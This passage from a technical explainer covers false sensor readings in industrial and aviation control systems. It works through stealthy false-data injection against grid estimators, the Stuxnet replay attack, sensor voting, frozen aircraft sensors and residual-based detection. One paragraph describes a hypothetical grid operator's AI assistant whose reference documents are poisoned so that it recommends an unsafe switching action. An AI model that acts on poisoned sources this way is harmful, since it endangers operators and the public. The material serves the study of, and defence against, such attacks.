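| Inflow meter | (1, 0) | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Outflow meter | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Rate of storage | (1, −1) | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |

The computer chooses the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged, the exponent −1 means the inverse matrix, and W holds each meter's weight, which is 1 divided by the variance of that meter's error. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those calculated from the best estimate. If its overall size exceeds a threshold τ, the computer reports bad data. Engineers set τ according to how many false alarms they will accept.

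Let a be the list of errors that an attacker adds to the readings, and c the error that the attacker wants in the estimate. Choose a = Hc. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the original residual, so if the unaltered readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too. This holds for any c, however large, and lowering τ doesn't help. In the table, c is (−0.02, 0), which makes the estimated inflow 0.02 too low and doesn't change the estimated outflow.

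If the attacker had falsified only the level, the readings would have been 0.07 for inflow, 0.05 for outflow and 0 for the change in level. With equal weights, the best estimate is an inflow of 0.0633 and an outflow of 0.0567, and each reading differs from its estimate by 0.0067. That may well set off the alarm, but because the three differences are equal, they do not show which reading is false.

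The glass tube adds a fourth row to H, again (1, −1), and an attacker working through the network cannot change its reading. The fourth entry of Hc must therefore be zero, so the two entries of c must be equal. The only errors that still pass add the same amount to both flows, and these can't hide a rising level.

Grid engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that agree with one another. But all the methods Liu and colleagues reviewed began with the residual test, on the assumption that bad readings usually make the residual large. That is reasonable for faults, since several meters would have to fail by exactly the right amounts to satisfy a = Hc.

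An attacker would need to know H, which is generally hard to obtain, and to control every meter for which Hc is not zero. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 of them was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

The proof uses a simplified, linear model of the grid, in which the same added error works whatever the present load. In the full alternating-current model, the readings depend nonlinearly on the grid's state, z = h(x) + e, and the corresponding error, h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), depends on the present state. This makes the attacker's task harder, but Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, find that the added difficulty isn't a reliable defence. Residual tests can still fail if the false readings together describe a condition that the physics of the grid allows, because the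 tests check only whether a set of readings is physically possible.

### Recorded normal values

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of false readings chosen to look normal. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attack routines, which popular accounts often treat as one.

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. It took over the controllers of the centrifuges' protection system. Before interfering with the valves, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. The controllers' original program kept running on the recorded values, but its commands no longer had any effect. The control-room screens and software alarms received the same recorded values.

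The operators and the original program agreed, but both were wrong. Langner thinks, but is not certain, that the malware also altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the separate small controllers for the relief valves treated any pressure as normal. Symantec, a security company that analysed this early version of the malware, likewise found that it replayed normal values to keep operators unaware, and that it prevented changes to the valves during the attack.

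A recording is harder to spot than a stuck reading. Distrusting a perfectly straight line would not have helped, because 21 seconds of real data contain the usual ripple. But the ripple repeats exactly, and a recording can't respond to anything the operator does. If the operator of the example tank opens a drain and the displayed level goes on rippling around 2 m, the display is false. (Watermarking, a detection method that adds small known changes to the controller's commands, exploits the same weakness.)

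The later routine, which dates from 2009, raised the speed of the rotors from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it spent 50 minutes slowing them almost to a stop and bringing them back up. It suspended the original program rather than replaying readings, so a display that took the speed from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. Since the rotors normally run at a constant speed, a frozen number would have looked right. Langner points out that experienced staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall.

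Wen lists these speed changes as an example of false data injection, but by Langner's account the attack sent false commands while the display showed out-of-date readings. Wen's simulation of a Stuxnet-like attack also differs from the original in that it sent the separator's controller random levels between 0.2 and 0.9 m. These would have looked erratic on a screen, whereas replayed values would have stayed close to the 0.5 m setpoint.

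How much damage Stuxnet did is unclear. The problems at Natanz that international inspectors reported in 2009 could have had other causes, because the centrifuges were unreliable anyway. Operators were used to seeing grey dots on their screens, each marking a disconnected centrifuge. Langner infers from the code that the attackers meant to wear the rotors out early and avoided a sudden mass failure, which Iranian engineers would have traced fairly easily. If he is right, the attackers relied on what the operators expected as well as on what the screens showed.

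### False alarms and false advice

Other attackers want to be noticed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (October 2025) warned of several recent incidents involving control equipment exposed to the internet. At an oil and gas company, attackers manipulated an automated tank gauge and set off false alarms. At a water facility, they tampered with pressure values, which degraded service to the community. On a farm, they manipulated the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo, creating conditions that could have become unsafe if nobody had caught the change in time.

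The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security attributes the growing abuse of such devices to hacktivists, who want media attention and pick targets because they are exposed. Such manipulation requires none of the plant knowledge that went into Stuxnet. The Centre doesn't say in its alert whether any controller acted on the false tank reading, or how staff interpreted the alarms. A false alarm may do little immediate harm, but repeated false alarms lead staff to take alarms less seriously, and an attacker could trigger them for that purpose.

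Aircraft crews face a similar problem with satellite navigation. Many airliners have a terrain warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. Someone who transmits counterfeit satellite signals can shift the calculated position, and the system may then issue a pull-up warning when there is nothing ahead. Pilots have reported such warnings at cruising altitude, where they are clearly false. Near an airport in cloud, the crew has far less reason to be sure that a warning is false. A radio altimeter gives some independent evidence, though it can't detect a mountain ahead. Switching the warning off stops the false alarms but also removes the protection against real terrain.

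A false document can have the same effect as a false reading. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of security risks from advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid operator who uses an AI assistant that looks things up in manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and the operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The review reports no actual accident of this kind. Checks on sensors would miss such an attack, since every meter could be working correctly.

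### Attacks on a test plant and a simulated reactor

Researchers have also attacked the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working water-treatment plant built for security research at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In one of the published attacks, they raised the reported level of a tank by 1 mm every second, which makes the controller hold back the inflow while the real tank empties. In another, they lowered a reported level by 0.5 mm every second, which leads towards an overflow, as in the drifting example tank. Most of the published attacks alter a single point, so they are easier to detect than an attack that makes several readings agree.

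Wen compares five kinds of attack on a simulated stirred-tank reactor. A model predictive controller is supposed to hold the concentration of a reagent at 2 kmol per cubic metre by changing the coolant temperature, normally 299 K, between limits of 276 and 322 K. Warmer coolant speeds up the reaction, which uses up more reagent. Each run lasts 1,000 s, and the attack starts at 200 s.

| Attack | Controller's response | Concentration in the reactor |
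|---|---|---|
| False sensor data: the reading drifts up by 0.002 a second | Warms the coolant, reaching the 322 K limit at 520 s | Falls to about 1.36 by 520 s (inferred below) |
| Changed setpoint: 2.5 in place of 2 | Cools the coolant to 290.2 K | Settles at 2.5 |
| False command: 0.1 K a second added to the coolant temperature | Lowers its own command to compensate, until it reaches 276 K at 430 s | Normal until 430 s, then falls to 1.36 by 660 s |
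| Denial of service: commands stop arriving | None, and the coolant stays at its reference setting | Wanders with outside disturbances |
| Time delay of 100 s | Works only in alternate periods of 100 s | Wanders periodically |

The last attack is closer to an intermittent denial of service than to a delay. Under the given formula, the controller's commands vanish for 100 s and then arrive on time for 100 s. A true delay would deliver commands late, which can make a control loop overcorrect and swing back and forth.

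Wen concludes that model predictive control can buffer false data for a while, and that the operator did not need to intervene until the coolant reached its limit. This is correct for the false command, which the controller cancelled for 230 s while the concentration stayed normal.

The supposed time for intervention seems to be wrong for the false sensor data. By 520 s the false drift had added 0.64 to the reading, so if the controller was holding the reading at 2, the true concentration was 1.36. The false command produced the same concentration once the coolant was at 322 K, which supports this inference. The concentration was therefore about a third too low before the supposed time for intervention. By keeping the displayed reading steady, the controller had spoiled the product, much as integral action does in the drifting tank. An operator with no second concentration sensor could still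 have noticed that the coolant had warmed by 23 K for no apparent reason.

The changed setpoint involves no false reading. In the simulation, the operator tries to change the setpoint back, finds it locked, and warms the coolant directly, but the controller undoes this. Wen compares it with the 2021 incident at the Oldsmar water plant, where the setting for sodium hydroxide went from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and an operator noticed. Anyone who knows the right setpoint can easily recognise a wrong one on a screen.

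No person took part in the simulation. Wen assumed that the operator has separate sensors and does what the controller would have done without the attack. Under that assumption, the operator's and controller's actions differ by whatever the attacker added to the command. The simulation therefore could not have contradicted the conclusion that the strength of the attack determines the strength of the conflict.

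### Telling an attack from a fault

An operator who suspects a fault will want to repair an instrument, but the repair may change nothing if the cause is an attack. Wen proposes a rule for when to stop treating a conflict as a fault, based on a probability calculated from how far the control input has moved from its normal setting. When this probability exceeds one half, the operator should consider an attack and measures such as disconnecting the network. During the false command, the probability passed one half at 257 s. The calculated risk passed half its maximum at 458 s, which Wen considers the more reasonable time to act.

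This rule measures the size of a disturbance, which is weak evidence of its cause. An ageing sensor that drifts by 0.002 a second moves the coolant along exactly the same path as an attacker who adds 0.002 a second, so the rule gives the same result for both. If an electrical fault sends the example tank's reading to 4 m, the controller shuts the inlet completely and the rule classifies the fault as an attack. If an attacker replays normal values and the controller's command stays at its normal setting, the rule detects nothing.

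Wen's later advice, to try to repair the fault and suspect an attack if that fails, is better. Wen also comes to think that disconnecting the whole network is unwise, because doing so would itself be an incident. At the example tank, an operator could save time by reading the transmitter's local display. If it agrees with the glass tube but the control room shows something else, the error entered after the measurement. A bad cable could also cause this, but in either case replacing the sensor would waste time.

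### Falsifying a signal or cutting it off

In *Safety Impact Analysis Considering Physical Failures and Cyber-Attacks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simulated a pumped cooling loop for experiment racks on a space station. Sensor failures did more harm than denial of service, even though denial of service leaves the controller unable to control the plant. Gradual sensor failures did the most harm. They simulated the sensor failures as accidents, but the controllers would respond the same way if someone falsified the same readings.

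In the sudden failure, a temperature reading on one branch of the loop jumped from 37 to 43 °C. The branch controller opened its valve, which overcooled the equipment and took flow from the neighbouring branch until that branch's valve adjusted. In the gradual failure, the main flow sensor's reading fell from 87 to 75 litres an hour. The pump sped up to compensate, although the actual flow had not fallen. The branch temperature began to oscillate and then settled at 41.3 °C, more than 4 degrees above its target.

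A false reading may be worse than denial of service, judging by the example tank. If an attacker cuts the link between the controller and the inlet valve, and the valve stays where it was, inflow still equals outflow and the level stays at 2 m until the supply or demand changes. A drifting reading makes a working controller overfill the tank in about 2,000 s. Similarly, in the reactor runs, denial of service left the concentration wandering, while false sensor data drove it steadily down. However, Wen assigns denial of service the maximum risk in a later simulation of the separator.

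Wu and colleagues base their ranking on only three runs. The gradual failure may have done more harm than the sudden one because it affected the sensor that controls the pump for the whole loop, rather than a sensor for one branch. Wu and colleagues themselves conclude that sensors used for global control need more protection. They also measure harm as a statistical distance between the loop's normal and disturbed behaviour, which doesn't count damaged equipment or lost experiments.

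They also assumed that the valves and the pump keep their last setting when commands stop arriving. This is the mildest form of denial of service as long as the heat load is steady. If the load doubled a minute after the link failed, the loop would overheat because its valves would be stuck at their old setting. A valve that springs shut when it loses its signal would stop the cooling at once.

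## How do duplicate sensors catch a false reading, and when do they fail?

Physical redundancy, a simple defence against a false reading, means measuring the same quantity with several sensors and comparing their readings. If the example tank has two level transmitters and one reads 2.00 m while the other reads 4.00 m, the controller still has to set the valve without knowing which reading to use.

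A designer can choose in advance how the controller handles a disagreement between the two transmitters. Using the higher reading protects against an overflow, but the tank will then empty if a transmitter falsely reads 4 m. Using the lower reading risks an overflow if a transmitter falsely reads low, and the average, 3.00 m, is wrong if either transmitter is right. Some functions can stop when the sensors disagree, as MCAS on the 737 MAX now does. The tank's controller can't stop so easily, because the pump goes on drawing water.

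### Three readings and a vote

A third transmitter makes a vote possible. If the three read 2.00, 2.02 and 4.00 m, their mean is 2.67 m, which matches none of the readings. Their median, or middle value, is 2.02 m.

The choice between the mean and the median matters once the controller acts on the result. If the false reading stays at 4.00 m, a controller with integral action that uses the mean will lower the water until the three readings average 2 m, at a true level of 0.99 m. The same controller using the median will bring the water to 1.98 m. A false reading of 40 m would cause the controller to empty the tank if it used the mean, but would not change the level it reached using the median.

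When one of three readings is false, the median always lies within the range of the two correct ones. If the false reading is above both, the median is the higher correct reading, and if it is below both, the median is the lower. If the false reading lies between them, it is the median, but it is close enough to the truth to do no harm.

Because the median of three readings hides a single bad one, a failed transmitter can go unnoticed for months unless it triggers an alarm, and the next failure leaves one good reading and two bad ones. Even a reported failure leaves the system without a spare. BEA's *Unavailability of the three IRSs, loss of attitude and navigation data* (2019) describes an airliner whose flight systems rejected one of three inertial units and used the other two for the rest of the flight. The pilots' navigation display did not change, but a vote could no longer have settled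 a disagreement between the remaining two units.

Voting also relies on most of the sensors being right. An attacker who can alter two of the three level readings can set the median to any value.

### When to shut down

A shutdown system has to turn several readings into one decision. Suppose the tank has a safety instrumented system, which is separate from normal control and shuts the inlet when the level passes 3.5 m. With two sensors, the designer can let either one trigger the shutdown (one-out-of-two) or require both (two-out-of-two). With three, designers usually compromise by requiring any two (two-out-of-three).

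Suppose each sensor has a probability of 0.01 of missing a real high level, and also of 0.01 of falsely showing one in a given month. If the sensors fail independently, two-out-of-three logic misses a real high level when at least two of them fail:

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298

The other results follow the same way. The last column assumes that a tenth of the failures are common-cause failures, in which one cause disables all the sensors at once.

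| Logic | Misses a real high level | Shuts down falsely in a month | Misses a real high level, with a tenth common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0011 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

(The false-shutdown figures treat two false readings in the same month as simultaneous, which is too pessimistic if staff repair sensors quickly.)

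One-out-of-two logic protects best against an overflow but causes twice as many false shutdowns as a single sensor. False shutdowns can do harm because restarting a plant carries its own risks, and people who lose production to a shutdown system may be tempted to bypass it. Two-out-of-two logic almost eliminates false shutdowns but misses twice as many real dangers as a single sensor, so adding the second sensor makes an overflow more likely. Two-out-of-three logic causes fewer false shutdowns and misses fewer real dangers than a single sensor.

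Common-cause failures remove much of the benefit. With β for their share of all failures, the approximate formula for two-out-of-three is

P ≈ 3((1 − β)p)² + βp

With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.00024 and the second is 0.001, so about four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. Adding a fourth identical sensor, with any two still able to trigger the shutdown, would lower the total only from 0.0012 to 0.0010. Halving β instead would lower it to 0.0008. Once a plant has three sensors, making them less alike therefore reduces the risk more than adding another.

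### How the safety standards treat this

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. For a protective function that acts only rarely, they define safety integrity levels by the average probability that it fails when needed. Level 2 requires a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and level 3 one between 0.0001 and 0.001. The three sensors on the tank would fall within level 3 if they failed independently, but only within level 2 if a tenth of their failures were common-cause. The full calculation also includes the logic unit and the valve, which can only raise the probability of failure.

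The average depends on how often staff test the equipment, because a hidden fault lasts until somebody finds it. Suppose a sensor develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years and staff test it once a year. Each fault then puts the sensor out of action for half a year on average, and half a year in every 50 gives the 0.01 in the example.

Besides the calculated probability, the standards set a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults a system can have and still perform its safety function. One-out-of-two and two-out-of-three logic each have a fault tolerance of one, while two-out-of-two has a tolerance of zero despite its second sensor. IEC 61508 includes a method for scoring β that gives credit for measures such as separating the sensors and using different technologies, and the resulting values for sensors range from 1% to 10%. IEC 61511 also calls for the shutdown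 system to be independent of normal control, so that one stuck gauge can't defeat both. At Buncefield, a stuck gauge defeated both the level display and its alarms.

The score for β comes from structured judgment, not measurement, although β contributes most of the final figure. Separately, Wen criticizes functional safety research for concentrating on common-cause and mechanical failures and neglecting failures in how systems fit together. Two Airbus cases involved both kinds of failure.

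### Two frozen sensors and a working one

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, left Perpignan for checks before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the three angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the cruise.

Albright reproduces the findings of BEA's official report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010). The two sensors froze within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°. The angles were close because the aircraft was flying steadily, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

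The crew later improvised a test of the protections meant to prevent a stall. Airbus's manual for such flights specifies about 14,000 feet for this test, but the captain let the speed fall at about 3,000 feet. The two frozen sensors kept reporting a normal cruise angle, so the protections did not act while the pilots waited for them. The limit speeds on the pilots' displays were also too low and fell along with the aircraft's actual speed, so the speed scale did not show that the protections should already have activated.

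David and Sartorius (2011), in *Hands across the sea*, infer that the third sensor still worked because the stall warning sounded close to the correct angle. The computers had therefore not discarded the third reading altogether, although the two frozen sensors had disabled the protections. The captain responded to the warning in the usual way, by adding thrust and lowering the nose. But the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up, and the extra thrust pitched the aircraft up to more than 50°. It crashed into the sea about a minute after the first warning. According to BEA's *Information Sheet I*, all seven people on board died.

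Six years later, the same kind of fault triggered a protection when it was not needed. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, describes how the readings from two of the three sensors froze a minute apart, at 4.2° and 4.6°.

At first the frozen readings did no harm. The protection acts when the angle of attack passes a limit, and this limit falls as the aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound. By 8:03 the limit had fallen to 4.2°, and the computers were using an angle 0.3° above it. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. He pulled back on his sidestick, but the descent reached about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over after about 45 seconds, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off near 27,000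 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet.

The computers compared each sensor with the mean of all three and rejected any that differed from it by more than a set limit. This test works against one bad sensor, but when two bad sensors agree, it can reject the good one. If two of the tank's transmitters stick at 2.00 m while the third correctly reads 2.60 m, the mean is 2.20 m, which is 0.20 m from each stuck reading and 0.40 m from the correct one. The correct reading is always twice as far from the mean as the stuck ones, so it reaches the limit first.

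The aircraft's computers rejected the working sensor, sensor 3, about a minute after the autopilot was disengaged. This did not cause the dive, because the computers used only the first two sensors for control as long as both passed the test, but it misled the people looking for the fault. The fault display listed sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed its readings if necessary. The crew did so at 8:36, but nothing changed. Meanwhile, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level.

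An automatic message sent the values from all three sensors to the ground at 8:11. At 8:52 the technicians, who had studied the values, suggested that the first two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit at 8:59. Because the third had already been rejected, the computers no longer had enough data for the protection and turned it off, and the pilots could let go of the stick. The pilots had known within seconds that the automation was doing something wrong, but it took 55 minutes to find out which readings were responsible.

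After a separate A320 incident, Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, concluded that alerts and procedures have to help the crew find the false source, because modern aircraft can have many layers between a sensor and the crew. The same lesson applies to the Lufthansa flight. A message that only identifies the sensor that disagrees with the others misleads the crew when that sensor is correct.

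Airbus's immediate remedy was a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units when the protection acts wrongly. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory in December 2014. A later EASA directive, *Navigation* (2015), dealt with replacing the sensors.

### Instruments that fail for different reasons

The frozen sensors were of the same type and flew through the same cold air, so they were likely to fail together. Diversity means measuring one quantity by different physical principles, so that a single cause is less likely to produce the same error in each sensor. The example tank could have a float, a radar and a pressure transmitter.

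| Instrument | What it measures | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Float on a wire | The position of a body floating on the surface | A jammed wire or a leaking float |
| Radar | The time a radio pulse takes to return from the surface | Foam, deposits on the antenna or an echo from a ladder |
| Pressure transmitter | The weight of liquid above it | A blocked connection or a change in density |

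Suppose somebody fills the tank with a liquid 10% lighter than water. Three identical pressure transmitters calibrated for water would all read 1.8 m at a true level of 2 m. Because the readings agree, the controller would raise the level to 2.22 m to bring them back to the setpoint. If the tank instead had one pressure transmitter, one radar and one float, the radar would read 2 m and the float would read very close to 2 m, so together they would outvote the pressure transmitter.

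The refinery operators who believed a float over a radar had two kinds of instrument, and a third, such as a pressure transmitter, could have shown which reading was wrong. But different instruments respond differently to waves, foam and temperature, so staff have to accept larger differences between healthy readings. They also need spare parts and skills for three technologies. Different instruments can still fail together if they share a power supply, or if a technician calibrates them all against the same wrong mark on the tank wall.

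Several displays can depend on a single measurement. An aircraft's static ports, for example, are openings that sense the pressure of the surrounding air. According to Barthe (2007) in Airbus's safety magazine, a blocked static port makes the indicated speed, altitude and vertical speed wrong, along with the altitude that the aircraft reports to air traffic control. A pilot who then checks the speed against the altitude is comparing two readings affected by the same blockage. A blocked pitot probe, which faces the airflow, falsifies the speed but leaves the altitude correct.

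A more independent check compares the sensors with a different kind of measurement. According to the ATSB, Airbus published a change for the A330-900 in April 2025 that makes the aircraft stop using an air data source during the take-off roll if that source's airspeed differs from the ground speed by more than 30 knots. Ice or insects in a pitot probe don't affect the ground speed, so the difference would still appear even if all the probes failed together. Wind also makes the two speeds differ, so the limit has to be wide, and the check will miss smaller errors.

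### Separate readings for the controller and the operator

Designers also have to decide which instruments the controller and the operator will each use. If the controller takes the median of three transmitters, a screen that shows all three readings, not just the median, lets the operator see when one differs from the other two. A separate instrument, such as a transmitter with its own cable and display or a glass tube on the side of the tank, also gives the operator a reading that doesn't depend on those three transmitters.

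Suppose each route gives a false reading 1% of the time, and the two routes fail independently. With one shared route, the controller and the operator are both wrong 1% of the time and never disagree. With separate routes, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time, but they disagree about 2% of the time. In half of those disagreements, the operator has the false reading and may intervene against a controller that is working correctly.

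I think separate readings are usually worth the extra disagreements on a slow process like the tank, where the operator has time to check before acting. They are less clearly worth it in a cockpit, where two pilots may have seconds to choose between conflicting speeds. If nobody has planned how to resolve the disagreements, separate readings may only turn a hidden error into an unresolved dispute.

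Instruments that work properly can also cause false alarms. If each reading fluctuates independently by 1 cm (one standard deviation), the difference between the two fluctuates by 1.4 cm. An alarm set at three times that, 4.2 cm, would go off by chance in 0.27% of comparisons, or about four times a day with one comparison a minute. At a limit of 10 cm, chance alarms practically disappear. If the transmitter is stuck and the level rises by 2 mm a second, the gap reaches 10 cm after 50 s, long before the tank overflows, so a designer can use the wider limit here with little drawback.

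### One sensor, two different readings

Even a single sensor can give the controller and the operator different values. In February 2018, a Boeing 737 operated by Transavia France had disagreeing speed, altitude and angle-of-attack indications. The aircraft's right-hand angle-of-attack sensor contained two resolvers, which turn the vane's rotation into electrical signals. FlightGlobal reports that one resolver was blocked, and AeroInside's *Transavia France B738 at Paris on Feb 8th 2018* adds that the gears between the resolvers were damaged. On the flight of 7 February, the difference between the left and right sensors' readings probably grew on one pair of resolvers while it shrank on the other. An engineer who checked only the healthy pair could have concluded that the sensor was improving.

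Suppose the tank's transmitter sends 2.5 m to the controller and 2.0 m to the operator's display computer. The two computers could compare the values they received, but the comparison would not show whether the transmitter had sent two different values or one of the computers had misreported the value it received.

In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, analysed this situation as a story about a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, some of whom, possibly including the commander, are traitors. In the tank, the transmitter is the commander and the computers are the lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

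1. All working computers use the same value.
2. If the transmitter is working, they use the value it sent.

With one transmitter and two computers, if any one of the three may be faulty, no procedure can guarantee both that working computers use the same value and that they use the transmitter's value when the transmitter works. Suppose the controller receives 2.5 m from the transmitter and the display computer reports having received 2.0 m. If the display computer is faulty, the controller must use 2.5 m. If instead the transmitter is faulty and sent the computers different values, the controller has exactly the same messages, so it must again use 2.5 m. By the same reasoning, the display computer must use the 2.0 m it received, so the two working computers use different values.

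A third computer solves the problem, because each computer can pass the value it received to the other two and then take the median of the three values. If the transmitter sends 2.0 m to all of them and one computer passes on 4.0 m, the working computers have 2.0, 2.0 and 4.0 and use 2.0. If the transmitter is faulty and sends 2.0 m to one computer, 2.5 m to another and 4.0 m to the third, all three have the same three values and use 2.5.

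Tolerating one faulty participant takes at least four participants, counting the transmitter, and tolerating two takes seven. In general, tolerating m faulty participants takes at least 3m + 1. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement requires just as many. Signed messages remove this limit. If the transmitter attaches a signature that nobody else can forge, a computer cannot alter the value it passes on, and two different signed values for the same moment prove that the transmitter is at fault.

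The result applies when several computers must use the same value, any component may fail arbitrarily, and the messages are unsigned. Redundant flight computers that vote on each other's commands are an example, since healthy computers given different inputs may produce different outputs. Connecting the computers to the same wire does not solve the problem, because a faulty sensor can send a borderline signal that some computers read as 0 and others as 1. The result does not apply to one controller that takes the median of three separate level transmitters. Three sensors are enough to tolerate one fault in that case, because only one controller has to choose a value.

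Agreement among the computers also doesn't make the value true. In the example with the faulty transmitter, all three computers use 2.5 m, whatever the tank really contains. Lamport and colleagues point out that important inputs still need several separate sensors. An operator who reads the glass tube takes no part in the computers' exchange of messages, and if the tube shows 2.0 m, it would be a mistake to change that reading to match the computers' 2.5 m.

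## How can a false reading be caught by calculation?

Engineers can check the example tank's level transmitter without a second level gauge, because water that enters the tank must either leave it or raise the level. This kind of check, called analytical redundancy, compares a reading with a value calculated from other measurements. If each pipe has a flow meter, a computer can divide the net inflow by the tank's 10-square-metre cross-section to find how fast the level should be changing.

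If the reading jumps from 2 m to 4 m in one second, the tank would need a net inflow of 20 cubic metres per second, 400 times what the inlet normally carries, so at least one of the two readings is false. The new reading is usually the false one, but the reading also jumps when a stuck transmitter comes free, and then the new reading is true. A computer that rejected every impossible jump would keep using the stuck value.

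A drift takes longer to detect. In the earlier example of a tank whose level reading falls behind by 1 mm a second, the inflow is 0.06 cubic metres per second and the outflow is 0.05. After 100 s the flow meters have measured 1 cubic metre more water going in than coming out. That should have raised the displayed level by 10 cm, but the display still shows 2 m.

The water balance has two weaknesses. Flow meters are never exact. If the inlet meter reads 1% too high, the calculated level rises by 18 cm an hour in a tank where nothing is wrong. The balance also predicts only changes in level, so a transmitter that has always read 30 cm too high passes the check.

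### From a water balance to a residual

To stop the calculated level from wandering off, a computer has to correct it from the level reading, which is the very thing it is supposed to check. A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a model with noisy measurements, makes only part of the correction each time. For the tank, it repeats three steps every second:

1. Predict the level by adding the last second's net inflow, divided by the cross-section, to the previous estimate.
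2. Subtract the prediction from the transmitter's reading. The difference is the residual.
3. Move the estimate from the prediction towards the reading by a fraction K of the residual.

The fraction depends on how far the computer can rely on each source. If P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the transmitter's error, then

K = P / (P + R)

A noisy transmitter makes R large and K small, so the estimate stays close to the prediction. Each correction shrinks the variance of the estimate to (1 − K)P, and the next prediction adds a little uncertainty. If the transmitter's noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm and each prediction adds 1 mm of uncertainty, K settles at about 0.095. The residual then scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 1.05 cm as long as everything works.

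The table gives the average size of the residual for four faults, ignoring its sign.

| Fault in the level transmitter | Residual |
|---|---|
| Jump of 2 m | 200 cm at once |
| Constant bias of 30 cm | 30 cm when the bias begins, 1.5 cm half a minute later |
| Stuck while the water rises by 2 mm a second | Settles at about 2.1 cm |
| Drift of 1 mm a second | Settles at about 1.05 cm |

The bias disappears from the residual because the filter keeps moving its estimate towards the false reading until the two agree. The alarm therefore has to stay on after the residual returns to normal. With the drift, each second adds 1 mm to the gap and the correction removes K (0.095) times the residual, so the two balance when the residual reaches about 10.5 mm. By then the estimate is drifting as fast as the transmitter. If nobody responds, the estimate ends up about as wrong as the reading.

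### Adding up small errors

A residual of one standard deviation is common. On average, an alarm set at three standard deviations would take 44 samples to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, and would go off by chance once every 370 samples.

The cumulative-sum test does better because it looks for residuals that keep falling on the same side. Let zₖ be the residual at sample k, divided by its normal standard deviation. The computer keeps two sums, which both start at zero:

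S⁺ₖ = max(0, S⁺ₖ₋₁ + zₖ − 0.5)

S⁻ₖ = max(0, S⁻ₖ₋₁ − zₖ − 0.5)

Each sum loses an allowance of 0.5 at every sample, and the alarm sounds when either sum passes a threshold, often 5. If three residuals in a row are 1.2, 0.3 and 1.9, the upper sum, starting from zero, goes to 0.7, 0.5 and 1.9. Healthy residuals keep returning it to zero, while a lasting shift of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 per sample.

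Tables published by SAS, a statistical software company, give the average number of samples before an alarm with these settings.

| Lasting shift in the residual, in standard deviations | Average samples before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 (a false alarm) | 465 |
| 0.25 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 |

The figure of 465 is for both sums together. Either sum alone would give a false alarm every 931 samples, and SAS adds the two rates, so 1/465 = 1/931 + 1/931.

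The allowance determines which shifts the test detects fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the shift that the engineer wants to detect. This gives the shortest average delay of any such test with the same rate of false alarms. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, which is about what the drifting transmitter produces once its residual has settled.

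At one sample a second, though, a false alarm every 465 samples means 186 a day, which no operator would tolerate. By a standard approximation, raising the threshold to 12 reduces false alarms to about one every six days and detects the one-standard-deviation shift in 24 s. A threshold of 20 gives one false alarm every 49 years and detects the shift in 40 s. The higher threshold seems better for a tank that takes 2,000 s to overflow, but the 49 years should not be taken literally, because the calculation assumes that healthy residuals are independent and normally distributed. In a real plant, a sticking valve or a badly calibrated flow meter can push many residuals the same way and set off the alarm much sooner.

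### Staying below the allowance

If a transmitter drifts by only 0.5 mm a second, its residual settles at about half a standard deviation. This equals the allowance, so on average the drift adds nothing to either sum. Ordinary noise still pushes one of the sums past the threshold of 5 after about 38 further samples.

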